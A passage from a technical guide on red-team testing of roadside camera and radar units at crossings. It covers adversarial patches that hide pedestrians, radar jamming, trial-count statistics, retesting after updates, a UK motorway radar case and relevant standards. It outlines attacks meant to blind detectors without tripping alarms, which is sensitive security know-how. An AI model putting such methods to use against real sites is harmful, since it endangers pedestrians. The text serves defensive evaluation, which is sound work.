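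Timing each stage separately shows which one to fix. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), an intersection trial with automated vehicles, divides the total delay into perception, transmission, decision and the vehicle's physical response. *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration* (2026) used synchronised clocks to time a roadside camera and found median delays of 35 milliseconds in the device, 12 to the message server and 8 from there to the radio. The camera's software also suppressed repeat messages for 3 to 5 seconds, which suits traffic enforcement, but at a crossing a similar filter could delay the warning that the site can no longer detect road users.

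The same test can measure how much the site helps a car. In the most demanding roundabout scenarios in *CoInfra*, the vehicle scored 33 to 46% for how completely it perceived the critical moments with its own sensors, and 86 to 100% with roadside data added. An operator could drive each approach three times, once with the site's messages off, once with them on, and once with the site blinded. The car should perform no worse with the site blinded than with its messages off. If it brakes later in the blinded run, it is still relying on a report that the road is clear.

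### Attackers who know the site, and two attacks at once

The next team of testers should receive the detector's weights, the alarm thresholds and the map of zones, then try to hide a person without triggering an alarm. They should include attacks that stay just under each threshold, such as causing five misses in ten images when six would trigger an alarm.

The testers should also vary the number of patches. When Zheng and colleagues put three patches in the image instead of one, the accuracy of person detection with NutNet and YOLOv3 fell from 87% to 82%. They did not report three-patch results for the two certified defences.

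To test an attack on both sensors, a volunteer wearing a printed pattern walks to the crossing while the computer adds recorded jamming noise to the radar's data. As in the threat model, the site passes if it reports within the slack that the crossing is unobserved, even if it loses track of her. The two attacks should start together in some runs and several seconds apart in others, because a tracker that is already tracking her behaves differently from one that has never detected her. Some volunteers should stand still at the kerb, where both sensors are weakest.

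If this team fails to hide anyone from the sensors, the reason may be its limited skill or time, so the test report should state what the team knew, how long it worked and which attacks it tried.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a site fails silently in a share p of attacks, the chance of seeing no such failure in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial has a 1% chance of an undetected failure, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An operator who sees none in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without an undetected failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. The table gives the number of trials needed for other claims, including cases where a failure occurred.

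| Claim at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 10% | 29 trials | 46 | 61 |
| Rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The team has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the confidence figure is no longer valid.

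At three minutes each, 300 trials take 15 hours. If the team spreads them evenly over day, night, rain, fog and low sun, each condition gets 60. If none fail, the team can claim a failure rate below 5% in each condition, but claiming a rate below 1% in fog alone takes about 300 trials in fog. The claim also covers only the kinds of attack tested, so after 300 successes against one printed coat, the team can't assume the same result against a different coat.

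Images from one video are not independent trials, because the same light, pose and pattern affect all of them. If k people each walk past once and the camera takes m images of each, the images are worth roughly

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between images from the same walk. With 30 walks, 100 images each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 59. Without a single miss, they support a rate below 5%, not 0.1%. Filming for longer hardly helps, since the total can never exceed k/ρ, which is 60 here. More walks do help, with different people, clothes, routes and days.

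### Retesting after updates

A software update can change the detector, the tracker or an alarm level, and any of these changes can bring back a weakness that was fixed during the first tests. The operator should keep every test recording and replay them all through the new version before installing it. Because both versions receive identical input, the comparison depends only on the trials where their results differ. If the new version fails eight trials that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one failed, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about 2% of the time.

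Replays don't capture changes in the sensors themselves, so a shorter live test should follow. A live test is also needed after a camera is moved, a radar setting changes or a new building goes up opposite the mast.

National Highways, which runs England's motorways, uses roadside radar to detect stopped vehicles, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) monitors its performance. ORR's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) describes a test at opening and every year after. Staff compare the radar's alerts with 24 hours of recorded video, but they don't test the radar against attacks. The radar must detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles within 20 seconds, and fewer than 15% of its alerts may be false.

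ORR reported that 63.8 to 83.5% of alerts in 2022 were false, depending on the region. National Highways tried a software fix at three sites, where ORR gives false detection rates of 1 to 10% afterwards, and then installed it everywhere. But it had also changed the test method, for instance by leaving out alerts that the video could not verify. ORR asked for proof that the fix, and not the new method, explained the improvement. National Highways then applied both the old and new methods to data from before and after the fix at the three sites, and results improved under each.

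The averages looked better than the individual results. Nationally, the radar detected 89% of stopped vehicles in 2023 and took 12.2 seconds on average. ORR also says that 92% were detected within 20 seconds, which presumably counts only vehicles that the radar detected at all. If so, about 82% of all stopped vehicles were detected within 20 seconds. Highways Magazine reported that one scheme detected only 66%, and that fewer than half of the schemes reached the target when each vehicle had to be detected within 20 seconds.

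Highways Magazine reported that a third of the systems in the 2024 tests missed the minimum detection rate, even though the national figure met it. One day of video per site is also a small sample. If a radar detects 20 of 25 stopped vehicles, its true detection rate could be from about 59% to 93%.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

A supplier's test report deserves doubt if it has any of these features:

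- It tests only patterns that the defence was trained on, or none made by somebody who knew the defence.
- It scores how well the software finds patches, when the site needs to know whether the detector then finds the person.
- It gives no false-alarm rate, or gives one per image without converting it to alarms per day.
- It presents vehicle data as roadside evidence. The camera's height, downward angle and distance from the pedestrian should be stated.
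- It counts images as trials. Kloeker, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Quality Evaluation of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors*, used real data from a junction in Beijing, but their 472 test images came from only three sequences.
- A detector produced the "correct" answers. Kloeker and colleagues found the labels supplied with their test data so poor that they corrected them by hand.
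- It claims to cover radar but relies on public roadside recordings. None of the five datasets that Kloeker and colleagues found in 2023 contained radar.

### Standards that apply to the roadside

Rules for radio and electrical equipment apply to a mast as to other products. Ofcom lists the UK's Radio Equipment Regulations 2017 and its Electromagnetic Compatibility Regulations 2016, which include provisions for fixed installations. Compatibility rules require equipment to withstand ordinary electromagnetic disturbance, but not an attacker who adapts. In Europe, ETSI EN 301 091-2 covers fixed radars at 76–77 GHz. Radio standards of this kind can include tests of how a receiver copes with a specified unwanted signal, which is the closest they come to a jamming test.

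The best-known automotive standards apply only to vehicles. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but perceives the road badly. A roadside operator can adopt their methods by contract. Two general standards have a wider scope. IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic systems, calls for a security analysis when deliberate interference is foreseeable. IEC 62443, on industrial control systems, calls for components to keep their essential functions running during a denial-of-service attack.

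These standards mostly prescribe how to analyse risks and let the manufacturer choose which attacks to test. A certificate therefore doesn't prove that anyone has tested the equipment with a covered lens, a jammed radar or a pedestrian wearing an adversarial pattern. Zhang, Meng and colleagues found in 2024 that roadside perception had no standard evaluation method even for normal operation.

Road authorities can set their own requirements, as National Highways did for its radar, and an operator should ask the authority in writing whether its requirements include blinding tests. The purchase contract can require these tests even if the authority does not. A usable clause specifies the attacks, the number of independent trials in each condition, the maximum number of undetected failures, the time limit for the warning and the maximum number of false alarms per day.
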